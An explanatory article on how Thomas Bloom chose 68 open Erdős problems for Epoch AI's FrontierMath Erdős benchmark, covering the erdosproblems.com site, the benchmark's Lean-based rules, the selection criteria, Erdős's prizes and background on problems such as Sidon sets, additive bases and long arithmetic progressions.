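# Thomas Bloom's selection of 68 open Erdős problems for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark

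## Erdős problems, the website that collects them, and the benchmark

An Erdős problem is a mathematical question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) either posed himself or heard from someone else and liked enough to pass on. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these questions on the website erdosproblems.com and numbers them #1, #2 and so on. In August 2026, 652 problems on the site were open, and Bloom selected the ones that looked hardest and most interesting to him, which gave 68 precise statements. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published them on 1 September 2026 as a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) called FrontierMath Erdős. An AI system scores on it only by settling something that nobody had settled when Bloom made his selection.

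### Erdős and his questions

Erdős worked mainly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, most of them with co-authors, and for years at a time he lived out of a suitcase, staying with one friend after another. Throughout, he posed questions in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, often with a cash prize for the first solver, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Many mathematicians have a famous question named after them, but Erdős left many hundreds, which is why, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, "Erdős problem" became a category of its own.

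Most of the questions are short, and a few became central to whole fields. According to UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Erdős thought that a well-chosen problem could isolate the essential difficulty in an area and so give mathematicians a benchmark for their progress. A good example is #508, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which Erdős did not invent but did much to popularise. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint every point of an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7.

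### The website

For a long time nobody had the questions in one place. An institute in Hungary had scanned many of Erdős's papers, but the problems themselves lay scattered through them. Bloom works in arithmetic combinatorics, where Erdős's two main fields meet, and he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had simply forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use. Then he put it online, half expecting that no one else would look at it, with a couple of hundred problems and some code that ChatGPT had written for him. (Accounts of the launch date differ. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give 2023, while Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), give early 2024.)

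Bloom also hoped the list would come to show the limits of what mathematicians know. In a blog post quoted by Quanta Magazine, he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős never knew could solve many of the more obscure problems, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems". The 68 conjectures of 2026 are, in effect, his guess at that core, made while the more obscure problems were still being solved.

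The collection reflects much of Bloom's own judgement even before any problems are selected for the benchmark. He says in the site's FAQ that he does not plan to include everything Erdős ever asked. He includes a problem if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it. Other problems usually have to make sense and be interesting on their own, which excludes a remark at the end of a long technical lemma asking whether the bound can be improved. Bloom also rewords problems, looking for the most elegant version where Erdős was wordy and deciding what the sensible question would have been where he was ambiguous. The exact wording that people and now machines work on is therefore often Bloom's.

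In August 2025, when the site had nearly 1,000 problems, Bloom added a comment section to each one, and a community quickly formed. One of its most active members, Wouter van Doorn, worked for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. In November 2025 he posted progress on #1102, a question about square-free numbers, which have no repeated prime factor (for example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5). Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles and probably the best-known mathematician alive, thought he had found a flaw in the proof, but agreed that it worked after a rapid exchange of comments with van Doorn.

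Sawhney and Sellke counted 1,105 problems on the site at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open. By August 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, with 565 solved and 652 open. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, reports 1,221 problems as of 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open. Over that year the number of solved problems rose by 156, but the number of open problems fell by only 40 because Bloom kept adding new ones. The number of open problems is therefore a poor measure of how fast people are solving them.

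### What "open" means

On Erdős Problems, "open" has a weaker meaning than in ordinary mathematical talk, where it describes a problem that people have tried and failed to solve. Every open entry carries Bloom's disclaimer that the status reflects his current belief, that there may be literature he does not know of, and that readers should search for themselves before they put serious effort in. Sawhney and Sellke write that "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

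As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found the solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Solutions have been overlooked in other ways too. The mathematician Christian Pommerenke settled #1043, a question about polynomials, in a brief aside between two theorems of a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical literature, overlooked it. A 1984 paper answers #515 by proving a more general result in different terminology, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Both problems were still listed as open on the site in 2025.

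So the label "open" covers questions that specialists have attacked for decades and questions that perhaps nobody has looked at since Erdős wrote them down. Feng and colleagues, who ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 open entries in December 2025, concluded that the handful it settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. The label became somewhat more reliable after that autumn, as Bloom, Tao and others began to report when language models had searched the literature for a solution to a problem and found none. A failed search suggests that no solution has been published, but it gives little evidence of how hard the problem is.

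### Conjectures, graphs and growth

A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody proposes as true without a proof. Disproving it means proving its negation, and sometimes one counterexample is enough. Suppose you conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of a prime and at most three powers of 2. This holds for every small case you are likely to try. But according to the remarks on Erdős Problems, Bogdan Grechuk observed that 1,117,175,146 cannot be written this way, which disproves the conjecture.

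One example is enough to prove a statement of the form "there is a number such that ...", but disproving it requires ruling out every candidate. The site labels a problem "falsifiable" if a finite counterexample could disprove it and "verifiable" if a finite example could prove it. Huschenbeth (2026) notes in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site colours both kinds red, marking them as open.

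Many of the 68 conjectures are about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by lines, called edges. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that joined vertices always differ. A pentagon has five vertices, five edges and no triangles, and its chromatic number is 3. Two colours are not enough because they would have to alternate around the ring, giving the first and fifth vertices the same colour even though they are joined. A graph that needs at most two colours is bipartite, and the pentagon becomes bipartite if you delete any one edge. Problem #23 on Bloom's list generalises this. It is the conjecture that any graph with 5*n* vertices and no triangles can be made bipartite by deleting at most *n*² edges, and the pentagon is the case *n* = 1.

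Other conjectures concern how fast a quantity grows, and mathematicians have a shorthand for ignoring constant factors:

- *f* ≪ *g* means that *f* is at most some fixed constant times *g*. For instance 3*n*² + 50*n* ≪ *n*², since the left side never exceeds 53*n*² for *n* ≥ 1. Writing *f* = O(*g*) expresses the same thing.
- *f* ≫ *g* is the reverse: *f* is at least some fixed positive constant times *g*. When both hold, one writes *f* ≍ *g*.
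- *f* ∼ *g* is stricter and means that the ratio *f*/*g* tends to 1.
- o(1) stands for any quantity that shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. It often sits in an exponent. The function *n* log *n* is *n*^(1+o(1)), because the logarithm adds less and less to the exponent, yet *n* log *n* ≪ *n* is false.

A small letter under the sign, as in ≪_ε, allows the constant to depend on ε.

Problem #1, which uses this notation, is about sets of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* in which every subset has a different sum. {1, 2, 4} is such a set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, since 1 + 2 = 3. The question is how small *N* can be for a given *n*. The powers of 2 up to 2^(*n*−1) give a valid set with *N* equal to half of 2^*n*. Slightly smaller values are sometimes possible. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7} works with a largest member of 7, where the powers of 2 would need 8. Erdős conjectured that *N* can be reduced by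 at most a constant factor, which is written *N* ≫ 2^*n*. A disproof would need an infinite sequence of sets for which the ratio of *N* to 2^*n* gets arbitrarily close to 0, because any single set can be accommodated by choosing a smaller constant.

### The benchmark and its 68 conjectures

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark tests AI models on the problems Bloom selected. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the rules in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A model receives one conjecture at a time and must prove or disprove it, working alone and without internet access. In the standard run, it gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model must write its proof in Lean, and a program checks it, with no human grading and no partial credit. The best of the first five models tested resolved two of the 68 problems.

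Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Users write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step mechanically (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A large shared library, Mathlib, supplies results to build on, including much of an undergraduate degree and a fair amount of graduate material. The author must prove anything outside the library from scratch, which can be extremely laborious. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (#90) in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the argument cites a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score nothing because it failed to formalize the proof in Lean.

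Epoch AI checks submissions with a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement, using only Lean's standard axioms and leaving no gaps. This makes it very unlikely that a false proof will be accepted, but it does not guarantee that the Lean statement captures what Erdős meant, so a person has to check that by reading it. The statements for 48 of the problems come from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 17, and Bloom reviewed each translation. At publication, Epoch AI was still looking for more expert reviewers and warned that errors might remain.

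Those 48 and 17 make 65 problems, almost exactly a tenth of the 652 then open, and yet the benchmark has 68 conjectures. Sixty-three of the problems supply one conjecture each. Problem #713 supplies two, because it contains two separate questions about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given bipartite graph. The remaining three come from the plane-colouring problem, #508. A question of the form "what is the number?" does not fit a test in which one proves or disproves a statement, so Adamczewski and Bloom entered three statements: that the number is exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7. At most one of them can be true. A proof of any one would immediately disprove the other two, so a single theorem could settle three of the 68 entries, whereas a disproof of one would leave the other two undecided. (It is also possible that the answer depends on which axioms of set theory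 one accepts, in which case a model might be unable to prove or disprove some of the three.)

Bloom included only one part of each of three other problems, #208, #812 and #1206. A model that resolved the chosen part of #208, on the gaps between square-free numbers, would earn full credit for it even if the rest of the problem stayed open on the site.

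## How Bloom chose the problems

Before Bloom made his selection, he had criticised people for using the problems on his website as a benchmark for AI, and he and Adamczewski repeat the criticism in their paper. Erdős problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work anyone has put into them, so the number that an AI system has solved means little unless you know which ones. Many of the problems AI had solved by then were obscure, and the solutions used small changes to well-known techniques.

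Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* calls the problems a useful benchmark because there are so many of them, and Quanta Magazine suggests that a mixed collection suits a young technology with mixed abilities. A mixed collection is fair for a first look at what AI can do, because if every problem had been as hard as the unit distance conjecture (#90), early systems would have solved none and nobody would have learned much. But the total is hard to interpret when it counts #90 and a long-forgotten remark as one problem each.

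Bloom also disagreed with people who had concluded from the easy AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial and unsolved only because nobody had tried. He responded on 16 April 2026 with a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems", as he recalls in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). He thought AI would eventually make progress on a couple of the ten. About five weeks after the post, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in one of them, #90.

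The August selection is a longer and more careful version of that post. Bloom had already said in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, written for a different benchmark, that he wanted something like it. He hoped someone would soon organise and curate a set of formalised conjectures, in place of "the ad hoc approach taken so far".

### Difficulty, interest and a journal test

Bloom set out to pick "the most apparently difficult and interesting Erdős problems that remained open". The qualifier "apparently" matters because mathematicians can only guess how hard a problem is until someone solves it, though they can judge its importance by who has worked on it and what depends on it. Bloom writes in the commentary that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and realized it only when someone found a surprisingly simple proof. He expects that a solution to any of the 68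 would "with high probability" contain important new ideas, but he allows that some may have simple solutions.

Bloom chose from problems that were still open. By August 2026, people had been running AI systems on the site's problems for most of a year, and Google DeepMind had tried 700 open entries in a single project. AI had already solved the problems that were easiest for it, so even a random selection from the rest would have been harder for AI than the ones it had solved.

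He also required that a human solution to any of the problems, in either direction, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. This excludes conjectures that are interesting only if they are true. For example, a proof of the conjecture about primes and three powers of 2 would have been a substantial theorem, but Grechuk's disproof consists of a single number and would probably not have met the condition.

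A few of the chosen problems fit this condition awkwardly. One suitable whole number above 24 would prove #647, a question about how many divisors numbers have. If a model found that number by a long computer search, a high-level journal might well not want the result. (Perhaps no such number exists, or the smallest is far beyond the reach of any search, in which case #647 would need real mathematics.)

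Bloom did not require that anyone had tried hard to solve a problem. He says that "most" of the selected problems have received a great deal of attention in the past few decades, so some may be open only because few people have worked on them. A problem's history would show whether this is true of it.

Still, Bloom thinks the standard for inclusion was high. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. He names three of them, #90, #146 and #183, and describes them as famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

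### No quota and no upper limit

Bloom had no target number of problems in mind and ended up with 68. He also set no upper limit on difficulty, so the list may include several problems that nobody can solve. Some may even be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

The benchmark's format also requires that a problem can be stated in Lean using the definitions in Mathlib or short additions to them. This excludes few Erdős problems for lack of definitions, since most concern elementary objects such as whole numbers, points and graphs. The bigger obstacle is that Erdős often asked for the value of a quantity or the best estimate one can find, and someone must first turn such a question into a definite statement, as with #508.

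### One question from each problem

Some entries on the website bundle several questions together or leave the exact question vague. Adamczewski and Bloom give #138, #208 and #812 as examples. In these cases Bloom picked the question he thought best captured the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest of the candidates.

The choice of statement can decide whether a problem counts as solved. Problem #138 concerns van der Waerden numbers, which measure how long a row of coloured whole numbers must be before it contains evenly spaced numbers of one colour. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind system settled a variant of #138 that Erdős had posed, but the main problem stayed open. Bloom chose the statement that the *k*-th root of the *k*-th van der Waerden number grows without limit, so a model gets no credit for solving the variant.

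Bloom made a similar choice among the ready-made Lean statements. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library often has several versions of one problem, some weaker than others, and he picked the one he thought best represented the problem. A weaker version would have been easier for models to solve but would have had the same problem number.

Following his website's policy, Bloom also included problems that Erdős did not invent. He mentions #172, #431, #500, #508, #952 and #970. The plane-colouring problem, #508, is among the best-known questions on the site.

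### Independence

The selected problems are meant to be independent, meaning that a solution to one should not immediately solve another. If someone found such a link between two of them, Adamczewski and Bloom would consider it an interesting result in itself.

The three entries for #508 ("exactly 5", "exactly 6" and "exactly 7") are the deliberate exception. Consider three discoveries that someone might make:

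- A way to paint the whole plane with five colours would prove "exactly 5" and disprove both other entries.
- A way to paint it with six colours would disprove only "exactly 7". The number could still be 5 or 6.
- A set of points that needs six colours would disprove only "exactly 5". The number could still be 6 or 7.

The second and third discoveries together would show that the number is exactly 6, which would settle the whole question. The three entries make up 4.4% of the total score, but a model would have to find the argument again in each separate attempt.

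Elsewhere on the list, independence means only that no problem immediately implies another, so one new method could still solve several. Bloom's example is Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all sums of two elements are different. {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Seven of the problems concern these sets. Adamczewski and Bloom do not name them, but they are presumably #30, #39, #773 and #1206, which mention Sidon sets outright; #324, which asks for a polynomial whose values behave like a Sidon set; and #41 and #241, which replace sums of two elements with sums of three.

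Bloom concedes that a single new insight might answer all seven, though he would find this surprising. Solving all seven would raise a model's score by about 10 percentage points. Four other entries (#571, #714 and both parts of #713) are also related, since they all ask how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given bipartite graph. Two more (#89 and #1083) are about the number of different distances between points. The 68 entries are therefore fewer than 68 separate tests, but nobody can say how many fewer until the problems are solved.

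### Erdős's prizes

Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) recounts that Erdős offered money for hundreds of his problems. The reward was sometimes a token $10 or $25, but it could run into the thousands for a problem he considered important or difficult, so the prizes look like a ready-made ranking. People claimed only a handful of them in the twenty years up to 2017, which suggests that a prize is some indication of difficulty.

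Bloom used the prizes only as a loose guide. He says the list has many problems with large prizes and many with none, and that he left out some open problems with large prizes. The table gives examples of both choices.

| Problem | Prize | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| #30, the largest possible Sidon sets | $1,000 | Yes |
| #28, sets whose pairwise sums cover all large numbers | $500 | Yes |
| #89, distinct distances in the plane | $500 | Yes |
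| #712, Turán's problem for hypergraphs | $500 for any one case, $1,000 for all | No |
| Jumps in the density of 3-uniform hypergraphs | $500 | No |

The two omissions are about hypergraphs, in which an "edge" can join three or more points instead of two. Paul Turán, a Hungarian mathematician and friend of Erdős, posed one of them. He asked how many edges you can have before some group of points contains every possible edge. Erdős offered $500 for any single case and $1,000 for "clearing up the whole set of problems", according to *Problem #712*. Erdős posed the other, which the UC San Diego collection describes as open in *Jumping densities for 3-hypergraphs*. He asked whether a system of triples whose density is slightly above a certain threshold must always have a part that exceeds the threshold by a fixed amount.

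Bloom does not explain why he omitted any particular problem. He may have omitted #712 because it requires determining a value in each of infinitely many cases, and nobody can turn that into a single statement without first guessing those values.

Prize money is an unreliable basis for choosing problems. Erdős was inconsistent about the amounts, and where his offers conflict, Erdős Problems shows the highest one on record. He also attached some prizes very late. He posed the unit distance problem, one of his favourites, in 1946 and returned to it many times, but he first offered money for it in 1982, so a ranking by prize money in 1981 would have left it out. That first offer was $300, and the earliest printed offer of $500 that Bloom could find dates from 1995.

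Erdős also could not adjust his offers after he died in 1996, so the distinct distances problem, #89, still has its $500 prize even though Larry Guth and Nets Katz have since solved most of it. Bloom left it out of his top ten in April 2026 because it was mostly solved, and chose the unit distance problem as an example from the same field instead. By August AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom included what remained of #89 in the benchmark.

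The Combinatorics Foundation promises in *Erdős Problems* to honour the prizes that Erdős documented in his publications, but not those known only from lectures or second-hand rumours. The solution must also appear in a reputable journal, so a proof that passes Epoch AI's checker would not be enough to collect the money.

### The missing problem #500

Adamczewski and Bloom name #500 in their text as one of the selected problems that Erdős did not invent, but it is not in their table of the 68 conjectures. The mismatch is in the versions on both Epoch AI's website and the preprint server.

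#500 is the smallest case of Turán's hypergraph problem. You choose as many triples as possible from *n* points, but you may never choose all four of the triples that lie within any group of four points. Turán proposed an answer in 1941, and Erdős's prize for this case is $500, according to *Exact values for t₃(n, 4)*. When *n* = 3*k*, Turán's formula gives *k*²(5*k* − 3)/2 triples. For six points this is 14 of the 20 possible triples. As *n* grows, the proportion approaches 5/9, or about 0.556, and the best upper bound listed in January 2026 was about 0.561.

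Without #500, the table has exactly 68 entries covering 65 problem numbers, which matches the totals everywhere else in the paper, so it is not missing a row. Most likely, Bloom removed #500 from an earlier version of the list without updating the sentence, but neither he nor Epoch AI has said so. The problem as worded on the website is to find the value of a quantity, which may have made it unsuitable, but Turán's formula would have supplied a definite statement to prove or disprove. The list includes other conjectures that propose an exact formula, such as #107, the "happy ending" problem about points and convex polygons.

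The discrepancy doesn't affect any scores, but it shows how little of the selection process is on record. Problem #500 is the only one known to have come close to inclusion, and nobody has published why it was left out.

### One mathematician's taste

Bloom calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and does not claim that another expert would have chosen the same problems. He admits to a heavy bias towards the favourite topics he shares with Erdős. His research area, arithmetic combinatorics, includes Sidon sets and the sum–product conjecture, which is about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. In 2026 he and three other mathematicians disproved a version of that conjecture for real numbers. The version for whole numbers is #52 on his list.

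Nobody else drew up a list to compare with Bloom's. He left out 587 of the 652 open problems, and the paper gives no individual reasons, so readers cannot tell whether he omitted a given problem because it seemed too easy, too dull, or hard to state in Lean. It would have been fairly simple to ask two other specialists to choose from the same 652 problems and count how many all three picked.

Epoch AI agrees that the approach is "highly subjective" but says that even a coarse sorting is much better than none. Bloom argues that other mathematicians would make different lists but should find many of their favourites on his. Epoch AI also quotes his comment on its other benchmark of unsolved problems. He expected every mathematician to wonder about some entries, "why on earth did they include that?", and would be satisfied if they found others that obviously belonged.

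These replies are good enough to support the broad claim that Bloom's 65 favourites are harder or more important than 65 problems drawn at random. He has read and edited every problem on the site, often tracing its history, so it would be very strange if they weren't. The replies give much less support to comparisons between individual problems. Bloom included #68 and not #712, so he preferred #68 for this purpose, but that is hardly any evidence about which is harder.

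### Comparison with FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, spreads the judgement over more people. It launched in July 2026 and has 50 problems. Working mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board then reviewed the proposals. The board consists of Bloom, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. It sorts problems by how much a solution would matter, using four tiers that Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines:

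- **Moderately interesting:** someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were at this level, though few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
- **Major advance:** a typical mathematician in a field as broad as number theory would take note, and would probably learn at least the outline of the solution.
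- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it, and it might be one of the best results of the year in all of mathematics.

When the board could not decide between two tiers, it chose the lower one, because it did not want to downgrade a problem after an AI had solved it.

Bloom's condition for the Erdős list, a paper in a high-level journal that interests many people in the field, seems to fall around the second or third tier of Open Problems. It is therefore stricter about importance than the Open Problems minimum. Open Problems is stricter about past effort, though, since its lowest tier requires ten years and two independent teams. Outsiders can check this requirement in the literature, and it directly addresses the worry that a problem is open only because nobody has tried it. The Erdős list has no such requirement, although many of its entries would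 easily meet it.

A board gives someone a chance to object before a problem goes in, but it does not get rid of differences in taste. Litt writes in the commentary that he does not care for some of the Open Problems, although he is willing to defer to specialists. Bloom says that tastes differ widely within the board as well as among mathematicians generally.

Open Problems is also limited by its format. A computer must be able to check each solution directly, as it can with a particular graph or algorithm, so most questions that call for a general proof are ineligible. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A false conjecture on the Erdős list is still a fair task, because a model can disprove it.

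The Erdős list has no tiers, and every problem counts equally, from the plane-colouring problem to #647. A model that resolved the two most important conjectures would score 3%, the same as one that resolved the two least important.

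## The chosen problems about whole numbers

The published history of each problem shows how much attention it has had, how far people got and what stopped them. Of the 68 conjectures, 37 are about whole numbers. Bloom did not sort his list by subject, so that count and the four groups in the table are only a convenience. The table simplifies the one-line descriptions by Adamczewski and Bloom. In it, φ(*n*) is the number of whole numbers up to *n* that share no factor with *n*, and ε is any positive number, however small.

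| Group | Problem | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, divisors and related functions | #5 | For every *C* ≥ 0, infinitely many gaps between consecutive primes, divided by the logarithm of the position, come as close to *C* as you like |
| | #208, part 1 | The gap after a square-free number *s* is ≪_ε *s*^ε |
| | #364 | No three consecutive numbers are all powerful (a powerful number is divisible by *p*² whenever it is divisible by a prime *p*) |
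| | #371 | For exactly half of all *n*, the largest prime factor of *n* + 1 is bigger than that of *n* |
| | #431 | Two infinite sets exist whose sums *a* + *b* are exactly the primes, with finitely many exceptions |
| | #647 | Some *n* > 24 satisfies *m* + τ(*m*) ≤ *n* + 2 for every *m* < *n*, where τ(*m*) is the number of divisors of *m* |
| | #821 | Infinitely many *n* are equal to φ(*m*) for more than *n*^(1−ε) different *m* |
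| | #952 | You can walk to infinity on Gaussian primes (the primes among the complex numbers *a* + *bi*) with steps of bounded length and no repeats |
| | #970 | Given any *k* primes, every run of *Ck*² consecutive numbers has a member that none of them divides, for some constant *C* |
| | #972 | For every irrational α > 1, infinitely many primes *p* give another prime when you round α*p* down |
| | #975 | For an irreducible, eventually positive polynomial *f*, the values *f*(1), …, *f*(*x*) have ∼ *cx* log *x* divisors in total |
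| | #1003 | φ(*n*) = φ(*n* + 1) for infinitely many *n* |
| | #1057 | There are *x*^(1−o(1)) Carmichael numbers up to *x* (composite numbers that pass a standard test for primes) |
| Equations, digits, residues and others | #7 | There is a covering system with only odd moduli |
| | #68 | The sum of 1/(*n*! − 1) over all *n* ≥ 2 is irrational |
| | #126 | The pair sums of any *n* numbers have between them a number of different prime factors that grows faster than log *n* |
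| | #242 | For every *n* > 2, 4/*n* is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1 |
| | #322 | For every *k* ≥ 3 there is a *c* > 0 such that infinitely many *n* are sums of *k* *k*-th powers in more than *n*^*c* ways |
| | #376 | For infinitely many *n*, none of 3, 5 and 7 divides the binomial coefficient "2*n* choose *n*" |
| | #406 | Only finitely many powers of 2 have just the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 |
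| | #478 | The factorials 1!, …, (*p* − 1)! leave about 63% of all possible remainders on division by a large prime *p* |
| | #672 | The product of four or more evenly spaced numbers is never a perfect power, if the first number and the spacing share no factor |
| | #829 | The number of ways to write *n* as a sum of two cubes is at most a fixed power of log *n* |
| Sums, progressions and colourings | #1 | If all subsets of an *n*-element set have different sums, its largest member is ≫ 2^*n* |
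| | #3 | A set whose reciprocals have an infinite sum contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions |
| | #28 | If every large number is a sum of two members of a set, some numbers are such sums in arbitrarily many ways |
| | #52 | Every finite set of whole numbers has nearly as many different sums or products as possible |
| | #66 | In some set, the number of ways to write *n* as a sum of two members, divided by log *n*, tends to a non-zero limit |
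| | #138 | The *k*-th root of the *k*-th van der Waerden number grows without limit |
| | #172 | However you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some arbitrarily large finite sets have all sums and products of distinct members in one colour |
| Sidon sets and their relatives | #30 | The largest Sidon set in {1, …, *N*} has √*N* members, with an error of O_ε(*N*^ε) |
| | #39 | Some infinite Sidon set has ≫_ε *N*^(1/2−ε) members up to *N* |
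| | #41 | If all sums of three members of an infinite set are different, its count up to *N* is, for suitable *N*, an arbitrarily small fraction of *N*^(1/3) |
| | #241 | The largest set in {1, …, *N*} with all sums of three members different has ∼ *N*^(1/3) members |
| | #324 | For some polynomial *f* with whole-number coefficients, the sums *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) with *a* < *b* are all different |
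| | #773 | The squares 1, 4, …, *N*² contain a Sidon set with *N*^(1−o(1)) members |
| | #1206, part 1 | The cubes 1, 8, …, *N*³ contain a Sidon set with ≫ *N* members |

### Long progressions in thick sets (#3)

An arithmetic progression is a run of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Problem #3 is the conjecture that a set of whole numbers contains progressions of every length if the reciprocals of its members add up to infinity. The conjecture does not apply to the squares, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2. The reciprocals of the primes do add up to infinity, so the conjecture would imply that the primes contain progressions of every length. According to Erdős Problems, Erdős thought this was the "only way to approach" that fact about primes. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the result for primes in 2008 by another route, without settling #3.

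Erdős and Turán made a weaker conjecture in 1936, about sets that contain a positive fraction of all whole numbers. Klaus Roth proved it for three-term progressions in 1952, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for all lengths in 1975. In a 1976 talk in memory of Turán, Erdős offered a prize for the version with reciprocals.

The usual approach is to bound *r*ₖ(*N*), the size of the largest subset of {1, …, *N*} without a *k*-term progression. Suppose that *r*ₖ(*N*) ≪ *N*/(log *N*)^(1+*c*) for some positive *c*. Split a set with no *k*-term progression into blocks, with block *j* running from 2^*j* to 2^(*j*+1). Each block has at most about 2^*j*/*j*^(1+*c*) members, and each member's reciprocal is at most 1/2^*j*, so the block's reciprocals add up to at most a constant times 1/*j*^(1+*c*). The sum over all blocks is therefore finite. This means that any set whose reciprocals have an infinite sum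 must contain a *k*-term progression, so a bound of this kind for every *k* would prove the conjecture.

For *k* = 3, Bloom and Olof Sisask got past this threshold in 2020. Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka went much further in 2023, showing that *r*₃(*N*) is smaller than *N* divided by any fixed power of log *N*. Known methods do not reach the threshold for four or more terms. For *k* = 4, the best result on the website is Green and Tao's from 2017, which saves only a small power of log *N*, when more than the first power is needed. For longer progressions, James Leng, Ashwin Sah and Mehtaab Sawhney proved in 2024 that *r*ₖ(*N*) ≪ *N*/exp((log log *N*)^*c*) for some positive *c* that depends on *k*. Since log *N* is exp(log log *N*), this saves less than any fixed power of log *N* whenever *c* is below 1.

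### Sums of two members (#28)

Problem #28 is also about how structure appears in a thick enough set. Here, a set is thick enough if every sufficiently large number is a sum of two of its members. Mathematicians call such a set a basis. Erdős and Turán conjectured in 1941 that, for any basis and any number k, some number is a sum of two members in at least k ways.

A basis with few members is easy to build. Let *B* consist of 0 and all sums of different powers of 4, so that *B* = {0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, …}, and take as the basis the members of *B* together with their doubles. Every whole number is a member of *B* plus the double of a member, because *B* supplies the binary digits in every other place and the doubles supply the rest. Up to a constant factor, this basis has √*N* members no larger than *N*, which is the fewest any basis can have. But 21 is a sum of two members in four ways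 (0 + 21, 1 + 20, 4 + 17 and 5 + 16), 85 in eight, and each further power of 4 doubles the number of ways. The conjecture is that the number of ways has no upper limit in any basis.

Partial results are very weak. The contributor mdevos (2007) writes in the Open Problem Garden, an online collection of unsolved problems, that there has been "relatively little progress on it despite considerable attention". Gabriel Dirac showed that the number of ways cannot be constant from some point on. This follows from parity. If 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 count separately, the sums for *n* come in pairs unless *n* is twice a member of the set. The count is therefore odd for infinitely many *n* and even for all odd *n*.

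The conjecture says that the number of representations is unbounded, but after seventy years of work the proved lower bounds are still in single digits. Borwein, Choi and Chu (2006), in *An old conjecture of Erdős-Turán on additive bases*, proved that if every number from 0 onwards is a sum of two members of the set, then some number has at least 8 representations. Konstantoulas (2013), in *Lower bounds for a conjecture of Erdős and Turán*, showed that infinitely many numbers have more than five representations, even if some numbers at the start have none.

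One reason is that averages don't help. Imre Ruzsa constructed a basis in which even the average of the squares of the counts stays bounded, so the numbers with many representations may be extremely rare, and a proof has to find them individually. Mathematicians know exactly which patterns of representation counts are possible when negative numbers are allowed, but their methods don't carry over to sets of positive numbers, where there are no large negative members to cancel the large positive ones.

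Problem #66 asks whether there is a set for which the number of representations of *n* is close to a fixed multiple of log *n*. According to Erdős Problems, a suitable random set does this for all *n* outside a set of density zero. Erdős believed it was impossible to remove the exceptions. Bloom's entry poses the problem as the statement that such a set exists, so if Erdős was right, a model would have to disprove it.

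### Sidon sets (#30, #39 and relatives)

A basis has to reach every large number. A Sidon set, by contrast, may reach each number in at most one way. {1, 2, 5, 7} has ten pair sums if you allow a number to be added to itself:

- 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 + 7 = 8
- 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 + 7 = 9
- 5 + 5 = 10, 5 + 7 = 12 and 7 + 7 = 14

All ten sums are distinct. The differences between members are distinct too, because *a* − *b* = *c* − *d* would give *a* + *d* = *c* + *b*. In this example the six differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no gaps.

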